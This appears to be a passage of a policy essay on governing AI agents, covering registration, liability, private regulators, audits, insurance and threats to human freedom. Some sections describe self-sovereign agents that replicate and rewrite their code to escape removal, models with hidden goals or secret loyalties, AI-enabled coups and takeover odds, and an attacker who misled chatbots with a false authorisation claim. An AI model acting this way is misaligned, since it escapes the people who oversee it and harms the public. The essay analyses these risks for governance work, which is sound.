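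A company could register by filing its details and start work the same day, without asking for permission. Hobbyists who sell nothing and run agents only on their own computers could be exempt. Registration of this kind would restrict freedom much less than a licence, which an official can delay or refuse, but it would also do less for safety, because nobody would check the company before it started.

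Companies could also keep a record of each model's descent. The record would contain an identifier calculated from the model's weights, the identifiers of all its parent models (a merged model has several), the name of whoever made the changes, the compute used, and the tests run. A regulator could then add up the compute used by successive developers who fine-tuned a model, even if each stayed below the EU's one-third threshold.

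The system relies on builders to report honestly, but someone who has distilled a competitor's model without permission has a good reason not to disclose it. Changing a single weight changes a model's identifier, so a thief could present a stolen model as new unless someone compared its behavior with the original's.

Certificates can also be misleading. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One researcher found that the websites TRUSTe certified were less trustworthy than uncertified ones, presumably because the worst sites had the most to gain from certification. A government register should therefore show which entries have been checked and which are only the company's own claims.

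### Fault, strict liability and minimum capital

*AI Identity* (April 2026) found that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. Victims can still sue under ordinary law. In 2025, for example, a US federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability case over a teenager's suicide to proceed against a chatbot's developers.

Lawmakers who want a specific rule have to choose between fault-based and strict liability. Under a fault-based rule, the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays for harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care.

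Fault can be hard to prove when agents make the decisions. Hadfield and Koh cite studies in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. A lawyer looking for the people who agreed to fix prices might find none. Similarly, a company might sell a program that its agents wrote and tested, without any employee making an identifiable mistake.

Strict liability avoids this problem, but it could discourage useful products that carry some risk. It would be especially harsh on developers of open-weight models, who can't control how strangers use their models. A sensible compromise would be strict liability for companies that sell or run AI systems in dangerous settings, and fault-based liability for the developers of the underlying models.

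Neither rule works well if the company can't pay. Suppose a product has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and a $100,000 test would halve that chance. The test is worth doing, since it prevents $500,000 of harm on average. But a company with only $2 million can't lose more than that, so the test reduces its expected loss by just $10,000, and it would save money by skipping the test.

A minimum capital rule would require the company to keep more money at stake. In this example, it would need $20 million at stake before the test paid for itself (0.5% of $20 million is $100,000). Few five-person companies have that much, so a rule that applied to everyone would protect incumbents. The requirement should depend on what the product could do. A company that tunes a model to write restaurant menus shouldn't need any special capital, while one that sells software for power stations should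 need a lot. Compulsory insurance could let smaller firms meet the requirement without holding the full sum.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

Liability gives people a reason to obey the law, but developers could also build some respect for the law into the agents. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that agents refuse to break important laws even when their users tell them to. A completely obedient agent would carry out an illegal order that a human employee might refuse, resign over or report to the police.

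If the owner of a traditional company wants to falsify thousands of safety records, he needs staff to go along with it, and any of them might expose it. In a human-AI company with 2,000 agents and no staff, only the agents could object.

However, agents often lack the information to tell whether an action is illegal. The hacker who used Claude and GPT-5.2 told them he was an authorised tester, and breaking into a computer is lawful if its owner has agreed. Laws also differ between countries, and some are unjust. A developer would have to decide which laws an agent enforces against its user, and an agent that refused every request that might be illegal would be useless. With an open-weight model, the user might be able to remove the refusals by fine-tuning it.

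### Five people and 10,000 agents

An invented example shows what these instruments could achieve together. A five-person company downloads an open-weight model and tunes it to repair faults in industrial software. Its 10,000 AI agents write the training examples, run the tests and answer customers. The company sells copies of the tuned model to dealers in other countries, and one dealer supplies a water company. The model installs a faulty repair there that wrecks the pumps and causes $40 million of damage. The company that tuned the model has $300,000 in the bank and rents all its computers.

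| Question | Without the instruments | With the instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Whom can the victim identify? | The dealer, if it still exists; perhaps the five people, after a long investigation | The five people's company, the original developer and a named person responsible for the product |
| Who pays? | Mostly the water company; it must prove fault to recover even $300,000 | The five people's company, without proof of fault, up to its required capital |
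| Who can halt the model? | Each customer, but only its own copy | A registrar can withdraw the certificate, so services that check it refuse the model |

Without these instruments, the water company might learn from its records which model made the repair but not who tuned it. The original developer can truthfully say it never sold this version. If the tuning stayed below the one-third threshold, the five people wouldn't count as the model's provider under EU law. The water company could sue them in its own country, but it would normally need a court in their country to enforce the judgment.

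The instruments make identification much easier, because the agent's ID leads to the model's record, which names the company that tuned the model and the developer that supplied it. They help much less with payment. If the law required $2 million in capital, the water company would get back 5% of its loss instead of less than 1%. It would need insurance, or a claim against someone richer, to recover the rest.

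The model is the hardest part to stop. In the Chinese system, an agent must present a credential each time it calls certain services, so withdrawing the credential takes effect at the next call, but a copy that runs inside a factory and never contacts such a service would keep working. The register would at least help the authorities find the dealers and warn their customers. The 10,000 agents that made the product are easier to stop, because the cloud provider can close the company's account.

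If the five people had sold access over the internet instead of copies, they could have switched off the model for every customer at once. A government could recognise this safety benefit by requiring less capital from companies that keep a working off switch. Customers would lose some independence, since the seller could also cut them off over a dispute or a price increase.

Law-following agents would not have prevented this accident, because nobody gave an unlawful order. They would have helped if the five people had told their agents to fake the test results.

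These measures don't require a world government. The water company's country can't force another country to set up a register, but it can require its own utilities to buy only models certified by registers it trusts. Foreign builders who want to sell to those utilities would then have a reason to register.

### Agents that nobody owns

All these rules assume that a person or company stands behind the agent. Qu and colleagues, who include the computer scientist Dawn Song, define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can obtain the resources it needs and keep operating without ongoing human participation. It can work without supervision, manage its own money, move or copy itself between computers, and adapt when conditions change. They describe four levels on the way there:

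1. A human sponsor pays for the agent and can stop it by closing its accounts.
2. The agent earns enough to pay its own costs, but still depends on one host that can shut it down.
3. The agent copies itself to new hosts faster than people remove it.
4. The agent also changes its methods and code when platforms try to block it.

An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue covers the cost of the model, tools, cloud computing, transaction fees and failed attempts. The third level depends on whether new copies appear faster than old ones disappear. Suppose the number of copies would grow by 10% a day without interference. If defenders remove 8% a day, the number grows by about 2% a day and doubles in five weeks. If they remove 12%, it halves in about the same time. Defenders can therefore reduce the number of copies without catching every one, provided they keep removing them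 quickly.

In *On the Loose*, an essay in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball points out that the agents in the Hugging Face incident were not self-sovereign, because their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers. He thinks today's best models may already have the abilities needed to be self-sovereign. He expects self-sovereign agents to do freelance work online, where competition among them would push prices down until the agents could barely cover their costs. He thinks crime would sometimes pay better, including blackmailing people with embarrassing information pieced together from public and semi-public datasets.

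Ball nevertheless opposes a complete ban. He compares it to the War on Drugs and argues that it would push agents that might have worked lawfully into crime. He proposes instead that each agent have a permanent identifier, like an American's Social Security number. Agents that commit crimes would lose access to legitimate services and have their assets frozen, while law-abiding ones could keep trading. By default, he would stop ownerless agents from buying houses or operating bulldozers. He would preserve anonymous speech, but not anonymous orders for synthetic DNA or anonymous access to large amounts of computing power.

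His argument depends on agents having legal work worth keeping. If freelance work pays only enough to survive, as he predicts, an agent that could earn more from crime loses little by being shut out of the legal economy. An agent could also get around the restriction on bulldozers by paying a person to drive one. Qu and colleagues mention a platform that already lets agents hire people for physical tasks.

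Freezing an agent's assets may also be hard. Qu and colleagues recommend it too, but they explain that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the level of the underlying protocol. Cloud providers, exchanges and shops would instead have to refuse payments from the agent's wallet. Hu and Rong (2026) warn in *Sovereign Agents* that agents on some decentralised networks inherit the network's resistance to being overridden, so there may be no single operator to approach.

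Ball also suggests tying identifiers to a model or model family. If enough ownerless agents running on one model committed crimes, all the others on that model would lose access. He thinks this might encourage AI systems that do research at AI companies to align their successors well. But it would punish agents that had done nothing wrong, and a competitor could try to get a model blacklisted by committing crimes with it. Giving each agent its own identifier would be fairer, but a banned agent could switch to a new one unless identifiers were expensive or hard to get.

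### Should an agent be a legal person?

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that American company law might already let software use this status. A person could set up a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that makes it follow a program's decisions, and then leave the company with no human members. Other lawyers doubted that the courts would accept this. Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, thought such entities were possible and warned that they would be useful to criminals and very hard to deter. *The Agent Economy* (2026) notes that ordinary shell companies and trusts still depend on human directors or beneficiaries.

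Arbel and colleagues propose a more controlled version, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. AI systems would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it. An action on its behalf would have legal effect only if it carried a secure digital certificate, which would make the action traceable to the owners. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited permissions to other agents.

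Arbel and colleagues think A-corps would also solve a harder problem, which they call "thick" identification. To influence an AI system directly, a court has to know which system to punish, but agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to become stable units on their own. They reason that an AI manager needs money and compute for any goal it has, so it will share control only with agents that have the same goal. A-corps that give control to the wrong agents would waste their resources and fail. Those that survive would have consistent goals and would avoid breaking the law, because fines would take away resources they need.

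The argument is clever but depends on good enforcement. An A-corp that got away with fraud would gain resources and could outcompete an honest one. An A-corp with few assets would lose little if it were held liable. Many A-corps could also fail before only well-run ones remain, which is tolerable if the failures cause small debts but not if they cause serious accidents. The proposal also conflicts with The Intelligence Curse's ban on AI owning assets, since AI managers would control the A-corp's property even though humans owned the company.

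A-corps wouldn't give Ball's law-abiding, ownerless agents a legal status either, because someone has to own an A-corp. Qu and colleagues consider a limited legal personality that could cover them. Under it, an agent could be sued and fined, and would have to post a bond or carry insurance, but it would not gain any human-like rights. They worry that people would use this status as a "liability shield" by releasing an agent to do something harmful and then blaming the agent, so they would keep some liability for anyone who materially helps to deploy the agent or profits from it.

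That condition seems essential, because legal personality can give victims an extra pool of money to claim from but harms them if it replaces the people they could otherwise have sued.

### Unregistered agents and harms too large to pay for

Many companies don't know what agents they already have. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 82% of organisations had unknown AI agents running in their systems, although 68% said they were highly confident they could see their agents. Token Security, which sells products to address this problem, commissioned the survey, according to Biometric Update's *AI agents are already inside your digital infrastructure*. Even if the true figure is much lower, a national register that relied on companies to list every agent would miss many.

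It would be more practical to ask for identification when an agent needs something, such as a cloud account, a payment or access to a marketplace. Chan and colleagues suggest that websites offer a separate channel for agents, with faster service and fewer limits, to give honest agents a reason to use it. An agent could still avoid identification by pretending to be a person, and the puzzles that websites use to detect software are unreliable.

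Criminals will avoid an identity system or pay someone else to register for them. He and colleagues acknowledge that a "straw principal" can be a real, identifiable person without being the one responsible. Spain's data protection agency recently received its first report of a data breach allegedly carried out by an AI agent. According to Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue*, the agent searched for weaknesses, logged in and gained the ability to change personal data. An identity system would not have made that attacker carry an ID, so it could have helped only if the target had refused agents without one or if the attacker had needed one to rent the computers.

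Since some agents will always escape identification, it also makes sense to limit the damage any agent can do. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes "sandbox economies", digital markets where agents trade with one another and rules control how far events inside can affect the human economy. The rules have to be in place beforehand because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant. A simple example is a spending limit, which would have to apply to the whole company because 10,000 agents that could each spend $50 a day without approval could together spend $500,000 a day.

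Liability works least well when the harm is larger than anyone can pay for. A company with $2 million faces the same maximum loss whether it causes $40 million of damage or a pandemic. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that companies pay for the risk while they can still be sued. If there were 100 such accidents for every $10 billion catastrophe, each would carry an extra $100 million in damages. This would give a large developer a strong reason to be careful, but it would bankrupt a five-person company after the first accident. If a small company's product could cause a catastrophe, someone has to check it before the company sells it.

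## Licensed private regulators, auditors and insurers

A government agency would struggle to check so many companies itself, because its budget doesn't rise automatically when more companies start building AI. If companies had to pay private bodies to check them, each new company would fund its own oversight.

A private regulator would write detailed safety rules for its clients and enforce them. An auditor only reports whether a company has followed rules that someone else wrote. An insurer promises to pay for damage, so it has a financial interest in how likely that damage is.

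### A market for regulation

Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a system of private regulators in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). It would work as follows:

1. The government decides which outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which can be businesses or nonprofits. To get a licence, they must show that their methods achieve those outcomes.
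3. Each AI company must buy oversight from one of them, but can choose which.
4. The private regulator sets the detailed requirements and checks that its clients meet them.
5. The government tests the regulators' results, and can suspend, restrict or revoke the licences of those that fail.

The regulators could use very different methods. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) mentions hardware, benchmarks, complaint procedures and red-teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave.

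In the example of the five-person company whose model repairs industrial software, the government might limit how often such software damages equipment. One private regulator might test every new version on simulated pumps, while a cheaper rival might require a device that stops any pump running outside its safe range. Both could keep their licences if the damage stayed below the limit, and no official would have to decide which method was better.

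A private regulator needs a licence in each jurisdiction where it works, but it could hold several. A small company that sells its model in ten countries might then deal with one regulator instead of ten agencies.

### Cheaper or just more lenient?

Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. Clark and Hadfield don't want them to compete on quality, meaning how well they achieve the public's goals, because the licence is supposed to guarantee that. If a regulator could do a month's testing in a day without missing more faults, its clients would save money and the public would be no worse off.

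But a regulator can also cut its prices by inspecting companies less thoroughly, and some companies would prefer a lax regulator. The government can stop this only if it can measure outcomes, which is feasible for common harms, such as faulty repairs, but very hard for rare ones. Suppose the government tolerates one serious accident for every 10,000 years of company operation, and a lenient regulator allows ten times as many. If that regulator has 100 clients, they will have one accident every ten years on average. The clients of a careful regulator of the same size will have one a century, so in most years both regulators will have perfect records.

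For rare disasters, the government would therefore need earlier evidence. It could plant known faults in some systems and count how many each regulator finds, or re-inspect a random sample of the companies a regulator has approved.

### Paying regulators to stay vigilant

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies how a government should pay private regulators. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy the strategies that have earned others the most.

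Each regulator in the model chooses whether to invest in good detection tools. The tools cost 1 unit and, in the main example, catch 60% of unsafe companies. A regulator without them catches none. Companies see their regulator's choice before deciding whether to skip safety work to develop their product faster. Some companies are opportunists that behave safely only if their regulator has good tools.

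The government can pay in two ways. Under "bounty incentives", it pays a regulator for catching unsafe companies. Under "vigilant incentives", it pays every regulator, but takes the money back from any that missed unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2 units, a regulator's profit is:

| How companies behave | Bounty, good tools | Bounty, no tools | Vigilant, good tools | Vigilant, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
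| Safely only if the regulator has good tools | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Bounties fail because a good regulator deters the behaviour it would be paid to catch. After it pays for the tools, opportunistic companies start behaving safely, and it has nobody left to earn a bounty from. Raising the bounty doesn't help. Vigilant incentives solve this problem by paying the regulator for deterring companies as well as for catching them.

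They don't work perfectly, as the second row shows. Once every company is reliably safe, a regulator can save money by giving up its tools, and unsafe behaviour can then return. In the simulations, many, but not all, regulators invested in good tools where these were needed.

Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government agency that had equally good tools. The agency deterred more unsafe behaviour because it never stopped looking for it, but it also slowed companies down when the risk was low and society would have gained more from having the product sooner. Private regulators did this much less because they stopped investing where they couldn't deter anyone. This is an advantage only if the risk is low. When the model included large harms to outsiders, excessive regulation mattered much less and higher payments became worthwhile.

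The results depend heavily on the assumption that the government discovers every violation a regulator misses. If it discovered only one in ten, a regulator without tools would keep its payment 90% of the time, and the payment would have to exceed 10 units, not 1, before the tools were worth buying. Bova and colleagues accept that the government must monitor AI companies independently, and describe the market as a complement to government regulation. A government that dismissed its own experts to save money would undermine the whole system.

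The model also assigns each company to a regulator, so it doesn't test what happens when companies can choose a lenient one. Bova and colleagues expect that companies would probably pay more to regulators they thought would judge them favourably.

### The precedent of credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies are a useful test case because they did a similar job for profit. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and before the financial crisis of 2007–8 many investors could buy only securities with high ratings. The banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose the agencies and paid them. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed in value.

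This fits the worry about leniency, since a strict agency risked losing the bank's business to a competitor. Bova and colleagues, following Clark and Hadfield, see another parallel in the agencies' failure to notice new risks. An AI regulator that relied on last year's tests could make the same mistake, and its approval would falsely reassure people.

The rating agencies' punishment was also weak. The same three still dominate the business, partly because so many investors and rules depend on their ratings. A government could find it just as hard to revoke an AI regulator's licence if doing so would leave hundreds of companies without an overseer. It would need enough private regulators that others could take over the clients of one that failed.

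The advantage of a regulatory market over the old rating system is that the government would set the outcomes and check whether they were met. But investors learned too late that the ratings were wrong, even though mortgage defaults are easy to count, and the early signs of an AI catastrophe would probably be harder to read. The government could assign companies to regulators at random so that regulators couldn't win clients by being lenient, but this would also remove most of the pressure on them to cut costs.

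### What the new laws and the White House accord require

No government has built a full regulatory market, but two American states have passed laws that contain parts of one.

| Measure | Who is covered | What is checked | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, from 2028 | Whether the developer follows the Act and its own safety framework | A public report with redactions; possible fines |
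| California SB 813 | Auditors that want state recognition | The auditor's expertise, methods and independence | The state can suspend or end its recognition |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits compliance with state law on AI, from 2029 | The auditor's independence, competence and reports | Removal from the register; referral to the Attorney General |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Whether the company's own controls work | A board committee should see that the company fixes the problem |

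Illinois requires developers to buy an audit. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* notes that the frontier AI laws in California and New York have no such requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the audits to those that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of online platforms.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take only limited notes. The developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish the report within 30 days but can redact trade secrets and security details,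 and the audit rules entitle the state only to the redacted version.

The developer also writes the safety framework that the auditor checks it against. The Act lists the subjects a framework must cover, including the risks of using models internally, but doesn't say how safe a model has to be. A developer with a weak framework could pass the audit just by following it. According to Latham & Watkins, only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that needs an audit, $3 million is 0.6% of yearly revenue.

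Illinois makes companies buy audits but doesn't license the auditors. California will recognise qualified auditors but doesn't require developers to hire them. The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for these auditors, called "independent verification organizations". They may charge market rates but can't accept a fee that depends on what they find. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have set up a commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards for AI systems, but the final law doesn't include one.

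Developers still have some reason to hire a recognised auditor. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit done to a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This is a good compromise, because a developer can't use a certificate to escape liability.

California's other new law requires anyone who sells audits of compliance with state law to register. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor can't review systems it helped to design, or assign someone who held a relevant job at the client within the previous year. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for an AI company still has a reason to be lenient with it.

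The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the findings. The signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that it creates no new legal requirements.

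The accord doesn't establish who may be an auditor either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does have this gap.

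Governments may fill it later. A federal task force announced on 4 October has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report is due around the start of February 2027. Amodei's November proposal would put audits into federal law. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". That seems early for compulsory audits, since Illinois's don't begin until 2028.

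### What insurers can and can't price

Insurers have a stronger reason than auditors to be strict, because an insurer that overlooks a danger has to pay the claims, while an auditor may lose its reputation. In the nineteenth century, insurers of steam boilers sent out their own inspectors. An AI insurer could similarly charge less to companies that keep good logs, limit what their agents can spend, or have an off switch that works. Companies could still choose to go without these safeguards and pay more.

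Insurance works well for harms that are fairly common, limited in size and independent of one another, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. It can expect about $100 million in claims. If the losses are independent, the total will almost always be between $70 million and $130 million, so the insurer knows roughly how much to charge and how much to keep in reserve.

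Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a flaw in it hits all of them at once. The average yearly loss is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $10 billion in the year the flaw hits. An insurer that had saved only $130 million would go bankrupt, and most of its customers would get nothing. To avoid this, it would have to limit how many of its customers depend on one model, charge far more, or refuse to cover shared failures.

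Catastrophes are even harder to insure, because there is no record of past claims from which to calculate a price and the damage could exceed the insurer's wealth. Insurers also cap what they will pay, so they have little financial reason to prevent damage beyond the cap. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. It requires operators to buy private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents, and it limits their total liability. Frontier developers could set up a similar pool, which would give each of them a reason to care about the others' safety. But five-person companies couldn't contribute much to it, and the public would still bear any losses above the limit.

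Insurance therefore can't replace safety checks on the most dangerous systems, but it could take over much of the routine work. AICPA, the American accountants' association, and AIUC, a start-up that combines standards for AI agents with insurance, have taken a step towards this with a joint service. Desai reports that the service pairs an ordinary examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its agents, and repeats the tests every quarter. Quarterly testing suits fast-changing systems much better than a yearly audit.

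### Can AI do the auditing?

AI already does some of this work. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of AI model access. Without that help, people could hardly have studied 70,000 messages and the reasoning behind them in a few weeks. At the same price per review, AI assistance for reviewing 200 developers annually would cost $80 million a year, which large developers could easily afford between them.

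But OpenAI, the company under investigation, provided that access free of charge, and the model came from the same family as the ones that had taken part in the attack. The investigators therefore depended on the company for their main tool, and the tool might have shared the attacking models' blind spots, as Catalini and colleagues warn. A model might also judge related models too leniently. These concerns don't show that METR's findings were wrong.

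Neither of California's new laws mentions auditors using AI tools from the company they audit. The state could use its detailed criteria for auditors to require them to pay for their own model access, perhaps from a fund that all developers contribute to, and to use at least two models from unrelated developers.

An AI auditor is easier to test than a human one, because the government can give it thousands of cases with planted faults and measure how many it finds. This test covers only faults that someone thought to plant, so people would also need to check a random sample of the systems the AI had passed for faults it missed.

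The law still assigns responsibility for an audit to a human or an organisation. California defines an auditor as a person or a body such as a company, and Illinois requires the lead auditor's signature. AI can do most of the reading under these rules, but the signature gives little assurance if the signer can't tell whether the AI did it properly. The number of competent people therefore still limits the number of thorough audits, though each person could cover more companies.

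### Do these measures reach small builders?

So far, compulsory audits apply only to large developers. A start-up below Illinois's revenue threshold doesn't need one, none of the accord's signatories is small, and audits are optional in California. The Illinois definition of a frontier model includes the compute from later fine-tuning, so a small company that fine-tuned a very large open-weight model might count as a frontier developer. It would have to report serious incidents but still wouldn't need an audit.

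Customers and insurers can require certification even where these laws do not. A hospital can refuse to buy an AI agent that has no certificate, and an insurer can refuse to cover the hospital if it buys one anyway. Small software companies already undergo security audits that no law requires because customers and insurers demand them.

The difficulty is that audits cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $50,000 audit would take 5% of annual revenue from a company that earns $1 million, but only 0.01% from one that earns $500 million. Desai warns that the process will leave gaps across the market if small firms can't afford it. Compulsory audits at that price would also drive some harmless companies out of business, which would help the largest developers.

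Checks could depend on what a product can do, as capital requirements could. Many companies would need no checks. A company whose agents handle customers' money could pay a few hundred dollars for automated tests and buy insurance. Only companies with products that could cause severe harm would need an audit by human experts, and the government could subsidise audits for small firms. Most people could then build and sell AI without asking permission, and the scarce experts could focus on the most dangerous products.

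Private regulators, auditors and insurers would still miss builders who don't need customers, insurance or a good reputation. A hobbyist who gives a model away has no buyer to demand a certificate, and a criminal won't hire an auditor. A self-sovereign agent might buy a certificate to get legitimate work, but nothing would force it to.

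## What protecting human freedom requires

A government that wanted to find every builder whom private regulators miss would have to watch many people who had done nothing wrong, and that surveillance would make them less free. But if it left everyone alone, a few companies or officials might gain so much power that other people had little real freedom.

### Four kinds of freedom

Freedom can mean at least four things here:

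- The state doesn't spy on what people do with their computers.
- Private owners of AI can't dictate to everyone else.
- People can use and build AI themselves, in practice as well as in law.
- The public still governs itself, so voters can change the rules and remove the people who make them.

A policy can serve one of these and harm another:

| Policy | Freedom it serves | Freedom it may harm |
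|---|---|---|
| Monitoring all large computing jobs | Self-government, if it exposes a plot to seize power | Freedom from state surveillance |
| Letting anyone download the most capable models | Using and building AI | Self-government, if a small group uses a model to attack public institutions |
| Letting only a few companies build capable AI | Freedom from surveillance for everyone else | Freedom from private domination; building AI |
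| Paying citizens an income from taxes on AI | Freedom from private domination | Self-government, if people come to depend on the state |

Restricting AI to a few companies would let officials inspect only those companies and leave other people's computers alone, but everyone else would then depend on those companies. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that if a few companies controlled much of the world's cognitive labour, they could cut off a business they disliked or stage the equivalent of a national strike against a whole country. He calls his scenario a tail risk, and this part of it depends on rivals being unable to catch up cheaply.

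### When states and companies can do without people

Elections and courts are the obvious protections against such domination. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that the need for people to keep economies, states and cultures functioning may be an even more important protection.

About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so companies need people as workers and customers. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Even a dictator needs human police and soldiers, who can refuse his orders. Cultures depend on people too, because an ideology that ruined its followers' communities usually disappeared with them.

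AI could remove this protection gradually:

1. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to rivals that let AI decide faster.
2. Wages fall, so people have less to spend, and companies do more of their business with one another.
3. The state collects more of its taxes from AI companies and needs its citizens' work and cooperation less.
4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which removes the remaining obstacles to automation.

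People could lose influence without anyone planning it, even if every AI system involved followed its instructions. They might even get richer as it happened. In a worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many people can't afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

One objection is that institutions restrain each other, since governments regulate companies and voters can replace governments. Kulveit and colleagues reply that influence also works in the other direction. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to sway policy and public attitudes. Using one institution to fix another can simply move the problem to the second institution. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state instead of employers, which gives the state economic power over them.

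People might notice and stop it, as another objection holds, but they may not notice early enough. Carvalho cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on the workforce within 20 years, but only 28% expected it to affect their own job.

AI might also replace fewer workers than this argument assumes. Carvalho reports that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson expected AI to lower many people's wages without causing mass unemployment. They wrote this in 2023, before agents did most of the coding at any frontier developer, so their forecast is weaker evidence now.

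Democracies also spend heavily on people whose labour they don't use, such as pensioners, which suggests that votes can protect people with little economic power. But pensioners are a minority, and the workers who pay for them expect to retire one day. There has never been a democracy in which hardly anyone worked, so votes may not protect people as well there.

Kulveit and colleagues have identified a plausible mechanism. But it is hard to say how much people are protected by their usefulness and how much by the law, because no modern society has been able to do without its people, though countries that depend on oil revenue come closest.

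### Lessons from oil states

The Intelligence Curse bases the economic part of this argument on bargaining power. Powerful organisations look after people who make them money or can threaten their hold on power. Technology companies give programmers high salaries and free meals because a rival might otherwise hire them, and states build schools partly because educated people pay more tax. If AI did all the work, parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have no economic reason to pay for them.

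A government that depends on oil revenue is in a similar position. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The essays suggest watching how this share changes. If governments come to rely on AI companies as heavily as some now rely on oil, the curse is taking hold. The essays predict that AI's effect will be stronger than oil's because AI won't run out, which gives governments less reason to develop other sources of income.

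But oil states differ widely. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a public fund. The essays cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

Autocracies also differ in how well their people fare. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both very poor in the 1970s, and later had similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births to 9, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which leads rulers to spend more on their people.

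A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong objects that Norway and Congo, another of the essays' examples, differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference. The objection is fair, though Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer match. The commenter also doubts that AI could do every job without becoming dangerous itself. If the commenter is right, losing bargaining power would not be people's only problem, or their most urgent one.

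The evidence from oil is fairly encouraging for established democracies, provided they strengthen their institutions before the money arrives. It is much less encouraging for people whose main protection is their ruler's fear of revolt, because AI could help that ruler detect and suppress one.

### Coups without soldiers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine a more sudden loss of self-government in *AI-enabled coups*. They worry that a head of state, military official or AI company leader could seize power, even in an established democracy, because he would no longer need many people's help.

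People's ability to refuse orders is an important safeguard today, but a fully automated army would have no soldiers to refuse them. *Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025) points out that most soldiers would not fire on civilians even under direct orders.

Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. First, a leader could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Second, the head of an AI company could order his AI researchers to give the next model a secret loyalty to him. That model would build the same loyalty into its successors, and eventually armies and governments would be using those successors. Researchers have already shown that a model can hide its goals until it has a chance to act on them. Third, a few people could keep the best systems for themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design and political strategy. People staging a coup might not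 need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces stayed out.

Automated AI development makes it easier to build an AI system with a hidden loyalty. A research staff of hundreds would probably include someone who noticed the loyalty and objected, but a company where AI does all the research might have no such person.

Some readers replied that preventing human coups could be a mistake if AI itself is the greater threat. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future, a human coup would destroy a tenth of it, and a human coup would also remove the risk of an AI takeover. If AI otherwise has a 20% chance of taking over, the expected loss is 20% of the future's value without a human coup and 10% with one.

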